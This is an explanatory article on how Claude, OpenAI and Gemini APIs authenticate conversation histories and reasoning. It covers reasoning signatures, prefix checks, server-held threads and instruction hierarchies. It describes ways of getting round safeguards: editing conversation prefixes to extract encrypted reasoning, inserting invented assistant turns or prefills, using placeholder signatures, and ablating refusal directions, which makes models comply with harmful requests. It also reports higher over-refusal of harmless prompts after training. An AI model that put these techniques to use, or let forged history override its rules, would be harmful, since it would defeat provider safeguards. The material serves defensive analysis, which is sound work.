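1. The model reasons. The server encrypts the reasoning with a key that only the provider holds, and returns the result to the caller in a reasoning block.
2. The developer's program stores the block and sends it back unchanged with the next request.
3. The server decrypts the block. If somebody has altered or shortened it, this step fails. Otherwise the server puts the reasoning back into the token sequence that the model reads.

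On Claude, the block's `signature` field holds an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*. Any readable text in the block is a summary written by a different model, and newer models return no text by default. If a caller puts invented reasoning in the empty text field, the server ignores it and rebuilds the original from the signature.

A caller who damages the signature or edits the summary gets a 400 error, with a different message for each case. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* says an edited block is usually caused by a bug in the developer's program, which has either dropped a type of block it didn't recognise or rebuilt the message instead of sending back the original.

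Verification can also fail through no fault of the caller. Customers can reach Claude through Anthropic's own API, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex service, and a signature from one platform normally works on the others. On 23 January 2026, requests began to fail with an invalid-signature error. In the 05:22 UTC entry of its public incident log, *Elevated errors* (2026), Anthropic advised customers not to mix traffic between the three platforms, each of which still worked independently.

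Anthropic had a fix in place by 07:32 and closed the incident at 07:47, but responses that a customer had received from one platform between 00:00 and 08:00 could still cause errors if the customer later sent them to another. Anthropic didn't give a cause. The remaining errors suggest that platforms had issued signatures that other platforms couldn't verify. A later repair to the servers would not change those signatures.

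A valid signature shows that Claude produced the reasoning, but doesn't by itself show that the reasoning belongs to the conversation in which the caller has placed it. For example, a caller could return a genuine block but change the instructions that came before it.

### Model, conversation and account

Anthropic's rules against this, called preserved thinking, tie each reasoning block to the model that produced it, to the conversation before it and, on some models, to the customer's account.

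Each reasoning block records which model produced it, and the model check uses this record. A model can use its own blocks and those of certain other models. On Anthropic's own API, Claude Fable 5.2 can use reasoning from Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but none of them can use reasoning from Fable 5.2. Opus 5.5 can likewise use reasoning from Sonnet 5.5, but not the other way around. If the target model can't use a block, the server removes it before passing the conversation to the model. The request still goes ahead, and the visible text and tool calls stay in the conversation.

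The prefix check covers the system prompt, the set of tools and every message before the block. Anthropic advises developers to keep all of this byte-for-byte identical and to change a conversation only by adding to the end. Developers can freely change other settings, such as the maximum length of the answer.

Some common programming habits can make a request fail the prefix check. A program that writes the current time into the system prompt changes the beginning of the conversation with every request. A program that adds a reminder to one request and deletes it from the next edits an earlier turn. A link to an image that has changed since the last request, such as a "latest screenshot", also fails because the server compares the image's contents, not its address.

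The change may not come from the developer. Claude can use tools from an outside server through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* warns that a change to such a server's list of tools during a conversation counts as an edit for Fable 5.2's reasoning blocks, unless the developer has fixed the list in place. The same change doesn't count as an edit for blocks from Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5.

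The account check verifies that the block came from the account now sending it or from a linked one. Accounts in the same parent organisation are linked automatically. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the help article that announced the changes, gives privacy as one reason for this check. Because reasoning is encrypted, private information in it can go unnoticed in a transcript, and the check helps keep a leaked transcript from exposing that information. The check also makes it harder for someone whose account Anthropic has banned to continue the same transcripts from a new account.

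### An error or a dropped block

| Check | What has to match | Result of a mismatch | Reason code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The current model can use blocks from the model that produced this one | The server drops the block | `model_binding_mismatch` |
| Prefix | The system prompt, tools and earlier messages are unchanged | A 400 error by default, or dropped blocks if the developer chooses | `prefix_binding_mismatch` |
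| Account | The same account, or a linked one, produced the block | The server drops the block | `organization_binding_mismatch` |

Developers can choose how the server handles a failure only for the prefix check, using the `prefix_mismatch_behavior` setting. By default, this is `"error"`, and the server rejects the request and identifies the first block that failed. With `"drop_block"`, the server removes that block and every reasoning block after it, then answers. The setting applies to a single request, so a program that keeps sending the edited history has to include it each time.

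The setting requires a beta header, a line in the request that turns on a feature still being tested. The header also adds a list called `input_transformations` to the response, which gives the position of each dropped block and a reason code from the table. Developers can run a normal session with `"drop_block"` and use the list to find where their program edits the history.

Anthropic recommends the error for programs where a mismatch could only be a bug, because developers will notice an error more easily than missing reasoning. It calls dropping blocks a stopgap, since a model without its earlier reasoning may produce many more output tokens. The batch processing service has the opposite default and drops the blocks unless the developer asks for an error.

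### A four-turn example

Suppose an end user is planning a dinner with a Claude model. In four messages, the user asks for a menu, says that two guests are vegetarian, asks for a shopping list and asks for a cooking timetable. Claude reasons before each answer, producing four reasoning blocks, R1 to R4. The user then sends a fifth message. Before sending the request, the developer's program changes "two guests" to "three guests" in the user's second message.

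R1 passes the prefix check because the model produced it before the second message existed. R2, R3 and R4 fail because the model produced each after reading "two guests". By default, the developer gets a 400 error that names R2. With `"drop_block"`, Claude answers the fifth message using R1 and the visible text of all four earlier answers, and the response lists the three dropped blocks.

The result depends on where the edit is:

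| What the program changes before the fifth request | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, apart from adding the fifth message | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| The user's second message | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| The visible text of Claude's second answer | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| The system prompt | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| It removes R1 | Removed | Passes | Passes | Passes |
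| It removes R2 | Passes | Removed | Fails | Fails |

R2 passes in the third row because Claude wrote the second answer after that reasoning, so the answer isn't part of what preceded R2. The last two rows differ because each reasoning block also records which one came before it. A developer can therefore remove reasoning from the beginning of a conversation but not from the middle.

### The rollout from September to November 2026

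The prefix check started with Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.1*). At first the server enforced it only for accounts created on or after 31 August. For older accounts, it recorded a mismatch but acted on it only if the request included the new setting (Anthropic, *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*).

| Model | Launch | Prefix check, accounts created from 31 August 2026 | Prefix check, older accounts | Account check |
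|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Yes | No | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic wrote at the start of September that later models would enforce the check for all users, but it exempted older accounts on the next three models it released. It later dropped the exemption, but only for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, so a customer with an older account can still edit histories on the other four models without an error.

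It is less clear whether Claude Mythos 5.1, the restricted counterpart of Fable 5.1, runs the prefix check. Anthropic said at launch that the model didn't, and the help article's table omits it, but by November the developer guide listed it among the models with preserved thinking. The migration guide lists the error as a breaking change from Mythos 5.1 on Amazon Bedrock specifically, which suggests that the model's treatment differs between platforms.

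If customers use a gateway, a service that passes requests on to several providers, the age of their own account may not determine whether the check is enforced. In early September, the gateway OpenRouter told its customers that Anthropic largely did not enforce the check on requests sent through it. By November, OpenRouter said instead that some of the companies serving Claude through the gateway already returned the error and that the others could start at any time.

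### Why Anthropic made the change

Anthropic introduced preserved thinking to prevent distillation, the training of one model on the outputs or reasoning of another. In its announcement, the company doesn't mention invented messages that lead Claude to give unsafe answers.

The encryption was already meant to keep Claude's reasoning from people who wanted to train on it, but Anthropic found that a caller could edit the conversation before a reasoning block and get Claude to reveal its contents. The server has to decrypt the reasoning for the model, so it stays secret only if the model doesn't repeat it. Anthropic described the technique as common and publicly documented, and wrote that distillers often work on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts. It started with new accounts because it saw the highest concentration of this abuse there.

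In its technical guide, Anthropic described the purpose slightly more broadly, as stopping anyone from taking reasoning produced under one set of instructions and replaying it under another, possibly adversarial set. This covers extracting the reasoning, and it might also cover steering the model with its own earlier reasoning.

Preserved thinking is one of several measures against distillation. Anthropic also runs classifiers to look for it, and several recent models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer. None of this stops a competitor from training on the visible answers, which every paying customer receives. The prefix check protects the reasoning, which Anthropic considers especially valuable to distillers.

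Anthropic also makes a safety argument that a model trained on Claude's reasoning could gain capabilities it wouldn't otherwise have, without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. The argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much capability such a model gains and how many developers leave out safeguards, and the announcement includes no figures for either. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policy too, since a distilled model can compete with Claude.

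### Criticism and Anthropic's response

Anthropic faced public criticism over an earlier measure against distillation nearly three months before it introduced preserved thinking. Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with safeguards that users couldn't see. Anthropic apologised, saying "We made the wrong trade-off", as WinBuzzer (2026) reported. It promised to send suspected distillation requests visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead.

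Preserved thinking only partly addresses this complaint. A failed prefix check is easy to notice because it returns an error with an explanation by default. But when a block fails the model or account check, the server drops it without an error, and the developer sees a report only after adding the beta header. Without the header, the developer may notice only a slower and more expensive answer. Anthropic has documented all of this publicly.

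Other critics objected to the restrictions themselves. One, quoted by Fortune (2026), argued that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific and technological progress and is bad for humanity overall. He was speaking about Fable 5, but the argument also applies to preserved thinking, which makes it harder for outsiders to learn from the reasoning of the strongest models. Anthropic would reply with the safety argument about copies without safeguards. The two sides disagree about whether wide access to strong models does more good than harm, a question the technical details of the check can't settle.

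Developers also have a more practical reason to object, since shortening a long conversation or updating a system prompt triggers the same error as distillation. Anthropic accepts that such edits have legitimate uses. It offers supported ways to make most of them, and lets developers continue without the affected reasoning until they have rewritten their programs. It also points out that an unchanged history reduces costs by letting the server reuse earlier processing, but developers could already choose that benefit before the check existed.

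### Histories without reasoning blocks

The prefix check starts from the reasoning blocks in a request, so the server has nothing to check when there are none. A caller can therefore still send Fable 5.2 ten invented exchanges in plain text, followed by a real question.

Anthropic requires callers to return reasoning blocks during tool use. At other times, it recommends returning them but doesn't require it. It also suggests removing every reasoning block from the history as one way to recover from a failed prefix check.

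A missing reasoning block isn't a sign of forgery either, because recent Claude models adjust their reasoning to the question and answer simple ones without producing a block. The older manual reasoning mode required the last assistant turn in the request to begin with a reasoning block, but Anthropic relaxed that rule for the newer mode.

Even when a request contains reasoning blocks, the check detects changes to earlier messages but doesn't establish who wrote them. If a developer starts a conversation with invented assistant messages and Claude then reasons about the next question, the new reasoning block is tied to a history that includes those messages. Every later request passes the check as long as the invented messages stay the same. The check also covers only what comes before a block, so under the documented rules it doesn't protect the visible text after the last block.

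Anthropic can let developers drop the reasoning blocks and continue the conversation because a request without them contains no hidden reasoning for a distiller to extract. This is a weakness only if the aim is to authenticate the conversation, since someone who wants to mislead the model with invented text loses little by leaving the reasoning out.

### OpenAI's encrypted reasoning items

OpenAI says developers can use encrypted reasoning, in the field `reasoning.encrypted_content`, to carry reasoning across several turns when it isn't storing the responses. This applies to customers who choose not to have responses stored and to those in a programme under which OpenAI retains no data. OpenAI tells developers who manage their own conversation history to include the reasoning items in later requests, in a description reproduced in the forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with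 store=False (stateless)*.

OpenAI ties the items to the organisation that created them. The developers of LiteLLM, a library for calling many providers' models, discovered this when some of their users' conversations began to fail. Kankute, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) explain in *Incident Report* that these users spread their requests across several accounts to stay within usage limits. When a follow-up request went to a different organisation's account from the first, the server rejected it. This happened more often to users with more accounts.

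LiteLLM solved the problem by labeling each encrypted item with the account it came from. It uses the label to send the follow-up to the right account, then removes the label before sending the item to OpenAI. The incident took place in February 2026, seven months before Anthropic introduced its own account check with Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI rejected the request, while Anthropic drops the block and continues.

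OpenAI's definition of the field doesn't mention comparing the item with earlier messages, so it describes no equivalent of Anthropic's prefix check. Assistant text doesn't need an encrypted item. A request's input can contain earlier assistant responses, according to the *Cancel a response* page of OpenAI's API reference. A developer can therefore include a conversation with another company's model as ordinary text.

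### Google's thought signatures

Google attaches "thought signatures" to parts of Gemini's responses, including text and function calls (Google's name for tool calls). According to Google's *Thought signatures*, they are encrypted representations of the model's internal reasoning. Gemini 3 models require them only for function calls in the current turn, which begins with the user's most recent ordinary message.

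In Google's example, a user asks Gemini to check flight AA100 and book a taxi if it is delayed. Gemini calls the flight tool and returns signature A with the call. After the developer's program reports a delay, Gemini calls the taxi tool and returns signature B. When the program reports that the taxi is booked, it has to send back both calls with their signatures, or the server returns a 400 error. Once the user writes a new message, a new turn begins and the server no longer checks A or B.

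Google recommends returning signatures on text because answers may get worse without them, but says that omitting them causes no error. This may not have held for every model. In November 2025, a developer reported in *400 Invalid Argument with thought_signature on text parts* that one Gemini model rejected a history because its text had no signature, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview accepted the same kind of history.

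Function calls created by another model or by the developer's own program have no Google signature. For these calls, Google publishes fixed placeholder values that make the server skip the signature check. Google strongly discourages adding such calls, and Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes the placeholder as a last resort because it makes the model perform worse.

Anyone can use the placeholder, so a request that passes Google's check may still contain function calls that Gemini never made. The check is mainly useful for catching programs that lose signatures by accident, because without them the model would lose its earlier reasoning halfway through a task.

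| | Anthropic's newest models | OpenAI | Google's Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the server verifies | The block's signature, model and account, and the conversation before it | That the same organisation created the encrypted item and that it decrypts | Signatures on function calls in the current turn |
| What the caller can leave out | Reasoning from earlier turns, except a block between two that remain | Encrypted items aren't needed for plain assistant text, though OpenAI advises returning them | Signatures on text and on earlier turns |
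| How a history from another company's model gets in | As text and tool calls without reasoning blocks | As ordinary assistant text | As text without signatures, with placeholders for function calls in the current turn |

### Summaries that replace earlier turns

When a conversation takes up too much of a model's context window, compaction replaces the older turns with a summary. The summary becomes the model's main record of what happened, so anyone who can rewrite it can change much of the history at once.

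OpenAI's API can produce an encrypted summary, called a compaction item, for the caller to send back in later requests. OpenAI lists an `encrypted_content` field in this item, as in its reasoning items. Developers can't read the summary in this form, and any change to the encrypted text should make it unusable.

Anthropic can also summarise a conversation on its servers and put the summary in a compaction block. The prefix check then starts from the latest compaction block instead of the beginning of the conversation. Anthropic doesn't mention a separate signature for this block in its guide to preserved thinking. But the block is part of the checked prefix, so changing it should invalidate any reasoning that Claude produced after the block.

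Developers who write their own summaries often keep the last few turns word for word, together with their reasoning blocks. Those blocks fail the prefix check because the summary has replaced the turns before them. Anthropic believes compaction by the developer's program is the most common reason programs need changes. It recommends sending the summary and the next instruction in one user message, with no earlier turns or reasoning, and reports that this works about as well as more elaborate methods for most tasks. The method also passes every check automatically, but the server can't verify that the summary matches the conversation it replaced.

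## Keeping the conversation on the provider's server

When the provider stores the conversation, the developer doesn't send earlier answers back, so the provider has no copies to check. The provider saves each answer as it generates it and gives the developer an identifier. The next request contains only that identifier and the new message. The server looks up the earlier turns, adds the new message and gives the model the whole sequence, as if the developer had sent it all.

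In the dinner-planning example, the developer's program would send only the fifth message and the identifier of Claude's fourth answer. It couldn't change "two guests" to "three guests" in the second message or rewrite Claude's menu, because it would no longer send those messages. Unlike the prefix check, storing the conversation on the server works for conversations without reasoning blocks and covers the visible text after the last block.

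Storing a conversation on the provider's server doesn't show who wrote a turn before it arrived, so it keeps out invented assistant messages only if the server also restricts what callers can add. A caller could include invented messages in the request that starts the conversation, or add them later if the server accepts them alongside an identifier. The server would then store them with the genuine turns and give the model both on every later request.

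### OpenAI's responses and conversations

OpenAI has an older interface, Chat Completions, and a newer one, the Responses API. Developers using Chat Completions have to manage the conversation history themselves, according to OpenAI's *Migrate to the Responses API*. The Responses API also accepts a history that the developer manages, but it can instead continue from one that OpenAI has stored.

The simplest way is to name the previous response. In OpenAI's example, a program asks for a joke and then asks why it is funny. The second request looks roughly like this, with a made-up identifier:

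```
{
  "model": "gpt-6-astra",
  "previous_response_id": "resp_123",
  "input": "Explain why this is funny."
}
```

The joke isn't in the request, so the program can't alter it on the way back.

Developers can also create a conversation object with its own permanent identifier and use it across sessions and devices. Each new response adds to it. The object replaces an older one called a thread, which stored only messages. Conversations also store tool calls and their results, according to OpenAI's migration advice.

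A separate setting, `store`, controls whether OpenAI keeps a response. It is on by default, even for developers who never continue from a stored response. One of OpenAI's sample programs builds the conversation history itself and sends it with `store` turned on, so a stored response can answer a conversation that the caller wrote.

A caller can therefore put invented assistant messages at the start of a server-held conversation on OpenAI. The knock-knock joke in OpenAI's documentation contains one, "Who's there?". If a developer sends the joke with storage on and references the response in the next request, the model receives "Who's there?" again as its own earlier words. OpenAI bills all the earlier input in a chain again with each request, which shows that the model still reads the caller's original messages. OpenAI's *Create thread* documents that the older threads could also begin with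 a list of messages from the caller, each with a role.

OpenAI's guide does not say whether a caller can add assistant messages in a request that names a previous response, and its examples add only user messages. The server probably accepts them, because the `input` field takes assistant messages in other requests and OpenAI mentions no exception. Rejecting them would add little security, since the caller could start a new chain with the altered history.

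### Anthropic's message threads

Anthropic introduced message threads in beta on 2 November 2026. A developer adds a `thread` field with the type `create` to an ordinary request, and the server keeps the conversation, the system prompt and the tools. Later requests set the type to `continue` and include the identifier of the last response and the new messages.

Threads are more restrictive than OpenAI's chains. Each response can have only one continuation, so a thread can't branch. Some fields must also keep the values they had when the thread began. If one differs, the server returns an error identifying the field, and Anthropic tells the developer to either send the stored value or start a new thread.

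A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. If the dinner planner waits six minutes, the next request fails with a 404 (not found) error. Anthropic says to "replay the full conversation" in a request that creates a new thread.

The first request of a thread can therefore contain a complete history, including assistant messages from the developer's own copy. Otherwise, developers couldn't recover from an expired thread. The server has no stored conversation to compare with the replayed history, so the planner's program could now change "two guests" to "three guests" or rewrite the menu. Anthropic tells developers that earlier turns don't have to come from Claude, then introduces threads directly afterward without making an exception for them.

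On the newest models, the prefix check should still catch such an edit, unless the caller leaves out the later reasoning blocks.

Anthropic doesn't say whether a `continue` request may contain an assistant message as well as the user's new one. Either way, as with OpenAI, a caller can put an invented assistant turn in a new thread.

Threads suit automated work better than ordinary chat, because a program can call a tool and return the result within seconds, well inside the five-minute limit that a person reading and typing may exceed. Even in automated work, a careful developer has to keep a full copy of the conversation in case the thread expires.

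### Managed Agents

Claude Managed Agents gives the caller less control over the conversation record. By default, Anthropic runs the whole agent on its own infrastructure, including the loop that calls the model and passes tool results back to it. The developer's program sends events to a session, the term for a piece of work.

The program can send a user message, define an outcome for the agent to work towards, or return the result of a tool that runs on the developer's machines. It can also allow or deny a tool call that is waiting for approval, through an event that Anthropic's *Send Events* describes. Claude's own text reaches the program as an `agent.message` event. None of the program's events listed here writes a turn for Claude, so the program apparently can't start a session with invented assistant messages.

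Callers can still mislead the agent, because a tool on the developer's machines returns whatever the developer's program sends, true or false. But the server matches each result to a tool call by its identifier, as Anthropic explains, so the result has to belong to a call in the session. With a stateless API, the caller writes both the tool call and the result.

A caller could also paste a made-up transcript into a user message. The model might treat it as real, but the message's label would at least indicate to the model that the text came from the user.

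A server that records where each piece of text came from can use that record in security rules. In October 2026 Anthropic restricted the web addresses that a managed agent can open with its `web_fetch` tool. The agent can open an address that appeared in a user message, in search results or in a page it had already fetched with that tool. It can't open one that appears only in Claude's output, in an attached document or in the output of most other tools. Anthropic introduced the rule to reduce the risk of data theft, since an agent can leak private information by including it in the address of a page it visits. A stateless server could apply a similar rule, but it would have to rely on the caller to label the source of each piece of text correctly.

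OpenAI also offers hosted agent sessions. In OpenAI's sample code, the program sends an input event containing a message with the role "user". The sample doesn't show whether the server would accept "assistant" in the same field.

| | OpenAI's stored responses and conversations | Anthropic's message threads | Claude Managed Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented assistant messages at the start | Possible | Possible | Apparently not possible |
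| Invented assistant messages later | Probably possible | Unclear, but a new thread can contain them | Apparently not possible |
| Branching from an earlier answer | Possible while the response is available | Only by replaying the history in a new thread | Unconfirmed |
| How long the provider keeps the conversation | 30 days by default, with no 30-day limit for conversation objects | Expires after 5 minutes, deleted within an hour of last use | Until the developer deletes it, unless the developer hosts the agent |
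| Stated purpose | Simpler handling of context | Smaller requests and a faster start to each answer | Long-running and asynchronous work |

### Storage for convenience and storage as a control

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims that any of the three products prevents invented assistant messages. OpenAI recommends the Responses API because developers can set a single parameter instead of resending the history. Anthropic promotes threads as a way to send less data and get the first token sooner. Managed Agents comes closest to controlling who writes which messages, but Anthropic describes it as a way to run long tasks without building the surrounding software.

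Anthropic says its signatures on reasoning, a stateless alternative to keeping the conversation on the server, are meant to protect integrity. It also signs some readable text. When asked to summarise a long conversation, its server produces a signed compaction block, and it returns an error if the block's text no longer matches the signature. This check covers the summary itself, while the one in Anthropic's guide to preserved thinking covers only later reasoning. Anthropic could presumably sign ordinary answers in the same way, but it doesn't.

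In 2025, researchers at Microsoft recommended that providers either keep conversation histories on their own servers or sign them. OpenAI's stored conversations and Anthropic's threads keep histories on the provider's servers, but only for developers who choose to use them, and both let the caller supply a history at the start.

Optional storage does almost nothing to stop developers from inventing assistant messages, because they can use the stateless interface that both companies still offer. To prevent this, a provider would have to reject unsigned assistant messages in every request, including the first one of a conversation. Developers could then no longer use assistant messages to write sample exchanges or to bring in a conversation from another company's model.

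The provider's storage is more useful to a developer who doesn't trust the end users, because it keeps the history out of their browsers. The developer's server still has to choose the right identifier for each end user. The developer can get the same protection by keeping the history in their own database.

### Retention and contracts

Some customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts or answers after returning the response. These contracts conflict with storing conversations on the provider's server.

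Developers can turn off OpenAI's storage by setting `store` to `false`. They then have no stored response to continue from, so they have to resend the history, including the encrypted reasoning that the Responses API returns by default. A developer complained on OpenAI's forum, in *"Conversations" issue with "store": false*, that a conversation object also silently failed to keep new turns when `store` was off. The developer had expected the setting to turn off only the separate record of each response.

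Anthropic keeps much less in its message threads. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the contents stay in memory, encrypted with a server-managed key, and never reach permanent storage. Even so, threads aren't eligible for zero retention or HIPAA readiness, Anthropic's arrangement for customers who handle health information under US privacy law.

The server returns a 400 error when a customer with HIPAA readiness, such as a hospital, tries to create a thread, but it accepts the same request from a company with a zero-retention contract. The contract then doesn't cover the conversation in that thread, though it still covers the company's other requests. A programmer at the company could weaken its privacy protection by adding one field to a request, without seeing an error. This fits Anthropic's general rule that zero retention doesn't apply to beta products unless the customer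 has agreed otherwise.

Prompt caching, which also speeds up repeated requests, can be used under both arrangements. It keeps the model's intermediate calculations and cryptographic hashes of the text in memory, but not the prompts or answers. Customers with strict privacy requirements can therefore get some of the speed of a thread, but their program still has to send the whole history.

Threads, which disappear within an hour, change little about retention for developers who use Anthropic's strongest models. Anthropic or the cloud provider must already keep data for 30 days for Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and their predecessors back to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception. Developers can't continue a conversation from that 30-day copy, so they still have to resend the history or use a thread.

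Managed Agents is less private, because Anthropic keeps a session's transcript until the developer deletes it. A company with zero retention can turn on 30-day retention for a single workspace, a subdivision of its account, to use the strongest models there. But Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* warns that this setting doesn't cover Managed Agents sessions, which have to store data to work.

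Customers who host Managed Agents themselves can keep zero retention, but then they, rather than Anthropic, store the transcripts of what Claude wrote. Unless Anthropic can check these transcripts another way, self-hosting would remove the main reason to trust them more than the history in a stateless request.

### Branches, corrections and lost conversations

Many chat applications let people edit an earlier question and see a different answer. With OpenAI's API, a program can do this by continuing from the response before the edited question. The dinner planner's program would identify the first response and send "three guests are vegetarian" as the new message. Both branches would include the original menu, and the model would write new replies from that point on.

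Anthropic's threads can't branch, because each response can have only one continuation. To take a conversation in a second direction, a program has to create a new thread and resend the shared part of the conversation. This restriction could also cause trouble after a network failure. If the server has answered a request but the answer never arrives, a retry would refer to a response that already has a continuation. The program wouldn't know the missing answer's identifier, so it would probably have to resend the conversation.

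Storage also makes honest corrections harder. Suppose the shopping list contains a wrong price, and the developer's program detects the error before the user does. With a stateless API, the program can correct the price in its copy of the conversation and continue, but with a thread it has to add a message pointing out the mistake or replay the conversation with the corrected answer. The server can't distinguish that replay from a forged one.

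An identifier is useless to any other provider, so a developer who keeps nothing else can't move the conversation elsewhere. In the forum thread *New*, a developer criticised OpenAI's conversation objects for making applications depend on a paid service to hold their users' data. The developer also complained that the new interface couldn't list existing conversations, and claimed that OpenAI in practice kept responses indefinitely instead of for 30 days. Only this developer's word supports the last claim, and OpenAI's documentation contradicts it. Developers can depend on particular platforms too. Anthropic offers threads on its own API and several cloud platforms, but its launch announcement didn't include Amazon Bedrock or the Google-managed version of Claude.

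OpenAI also relies on the caller's copy of the conversation when stored state is missing. When a developer keeps a connection to the Responses API open, the server holds recent responses in memory for speed. If the server can't find the response a request refers to, OpenAI tells the developer to send the full context without an identifier, much as Anthropic does for an expired thread.

This makes it hard to combine short retention with a strict rule against accepting histories from the caller. A provider that deletes a conversation after an hour needs a way for the developer to restore it. The provider could accept the developer's copy without proof, as both companies do now, or give the developer a signed copy in advance. Otherwise the user would have to start again.

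## Models and classifiers that judge assistant text

A provider that accepts unsigned assistant messages can still limit their effect. It can train the model to give them little weight, or to refuse even when a message has already begun a harmful answer. It can also rely on the model to detect inserted text, or run a separate classifier over the conversation. These measures let developers keep writing assistant messages for ordinary purposes.

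### The authority of an assistant message

OpenAI ranks instructions by their source. In the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave, the order is:

1. Root: rules that nobody can override
2. System: rules that only OpenAI can set or change
3. Developer: instructions from the API customer
4. User: instructions from the end user
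5. Guideline: defaults that context alone can override
6. No authority: assistant messages, tool results and quoted text

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* illustrates its ranking of instructions with two requests. If a user asks for a roast, the model should generally provide one, because the request outranks a default rule against abuse. If a user asks for help making a bomb, a rule that no user can override takes priority over the request. By the same logic, an assistant message that reads "From now on I will insult you" shouldn't count as an instruction.

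OpenAI defines the assistant role as text "sampled from the language model", but also states that developers may send assistant messages the model never generated. It gives assistant messages the lowest authority, which suits both kinds because a model has no more reason to follow instructions in its own earlier output than in a forged message. OpenAI also tells the model not to let its previous messages influence how it interprets higher-ranking principles, so an invented turn in which the model decides that a safety rule doesn't apply should not change how it applies that rule.

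OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that it updated the chain of command, OpenAI's name for this ranking, and now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". The blogger thezvi compared the new text with an older one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", so assistant messages probably still have no authority.

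Anthropic calls its counterpart Claude's constitution. thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. The difference could matter for invented messages. To apply OpenAI's ranking, a model has to identify an instruction and the role it came from. A model with a settled character might reject an invented message because it would never have written it, even if the message contains no instruction.

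### Why text without authority still has an effect

Authority levels apply to instructions, but many invented assistant messages contain no instructions. For example, if a customer adds a discount to a shop's chat history, the added message is a false statement about what happened. Nine earlier answers in JSON form a pattern, and a prefill is the start of a sentence.

A model has to give assistant messages some weight to hold a conversation. If the user writes "make the second one shorter", for example, the model has to look at its earlier answer to find out what "the second one" is.

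The ranking is also only a tendency the model learns in training. No mechanism in the server removes or weakens low-ranking tokens, so the tokens of an invented message still enter the sequence and affect what the model writes next. Training can teach the model to respond to those tokens differently, but it has to succeed for every kind of message a caller might write. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported OpenAI's statement that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new edition.

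Users can also give authority to an assistant message. Under the 2025 rules, the model should ignore instructions in text that has no authority, unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to that text. For example, if an invented assistant turn contains a plan and the user replies "Yes, go ahead with that," the plan gains the user's authority. It has only the user's authority, so it can't override a developer's instruction or a root rule.

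This limit helps the shop only if its developer has given the model a rule to apply. If the system prompt says that only the manager can approve discounts, that instruction outranks a customer's request for "the discount you offered". If the system prompt doesn't mention discounts, the customer's request is the highest-ranking instruction on the subject.

### Refusals with more than one mechanism

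A safety system is fail-closed if it blocks when part of it breaks, and fail-open if it lets things through. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) argues that refusal in current models is fail-open. A model may have several internal features connected with refusal, but suppressing one of them is often enough to make the model comply.

They look for these features in the model's internal state, a long list of numbers *h* that the model computes at each token and each layer. A simple way to estimate a "refusal direction" *r* is to subtract the average state on harmless requests from the average state on harmful ones:

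r = average(h on harmful requests) − average(h on harmless requests)

Researchers can then remove the part of the state that lies along this direction:

h′ = h − (h·r / r·r) r

The dot stands for the product that measures how far two such lists point the same way. If the model stops refusing once *h′* replaces *h*, its refusals depended on that direction. Coalson and Hong start from this estimate and refine it by optimisation. Their training then repeats three steps:

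1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove that direction, and every direction found in earlier rounds, from the model's state at all layers and positions.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests with all of these directions missing, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to those of the original model.

The model can't reuse its old way of refusing, so it has to develop another. After ten rounds on Llama3-8B, a small open-weight model, removing all ten directions at once raised the share of harmful answers from 0% to 1%. The researchers also trained a version by removing only the newest direction in each round. Its refusals still depended on the same few features, and removing all ten directions raised the share to 97%.

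The method cut the average success rate of six kinds of adversarial prompt from about 28% to 1.6% across five open models. In these attacks, the caller controls only the user's message.

In a harder test using prefill, the researchers started each model's answer with the first 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. Averaged over the five models and all five lengths, the success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%.

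The results behind that average differ widely by model. For Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 5.5% or less after training and hardly changed as the prefill grew from 5 tokens to 25. For Llama3-8B, it stayed between 83.5% and 87.5%, which accounts for about 17 of the remaining 21.7 points.

Yet Llama3-8B had the lowest success rate of the five against adversarial prompts, at 0.5%. A model can therefore have many independent ways to start refusing and still rarely break off an answer it has already started. This fits the earlier explanation that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training aimed specifically at prefills.

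Their prefill test compared each model only with its own earlier version, so it doesn't show whether the method protects better than training on refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer. That training brought the rate below 5% for an older Llama model.

The training can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. On 50 harmless prompts worded to resemble harmful ones, Gemma2-9B answered 76% after training, down from 100%, and Llama2-7B answered 46%, down from 72%. Qwen2.5-14B improved from 94% to 96%.

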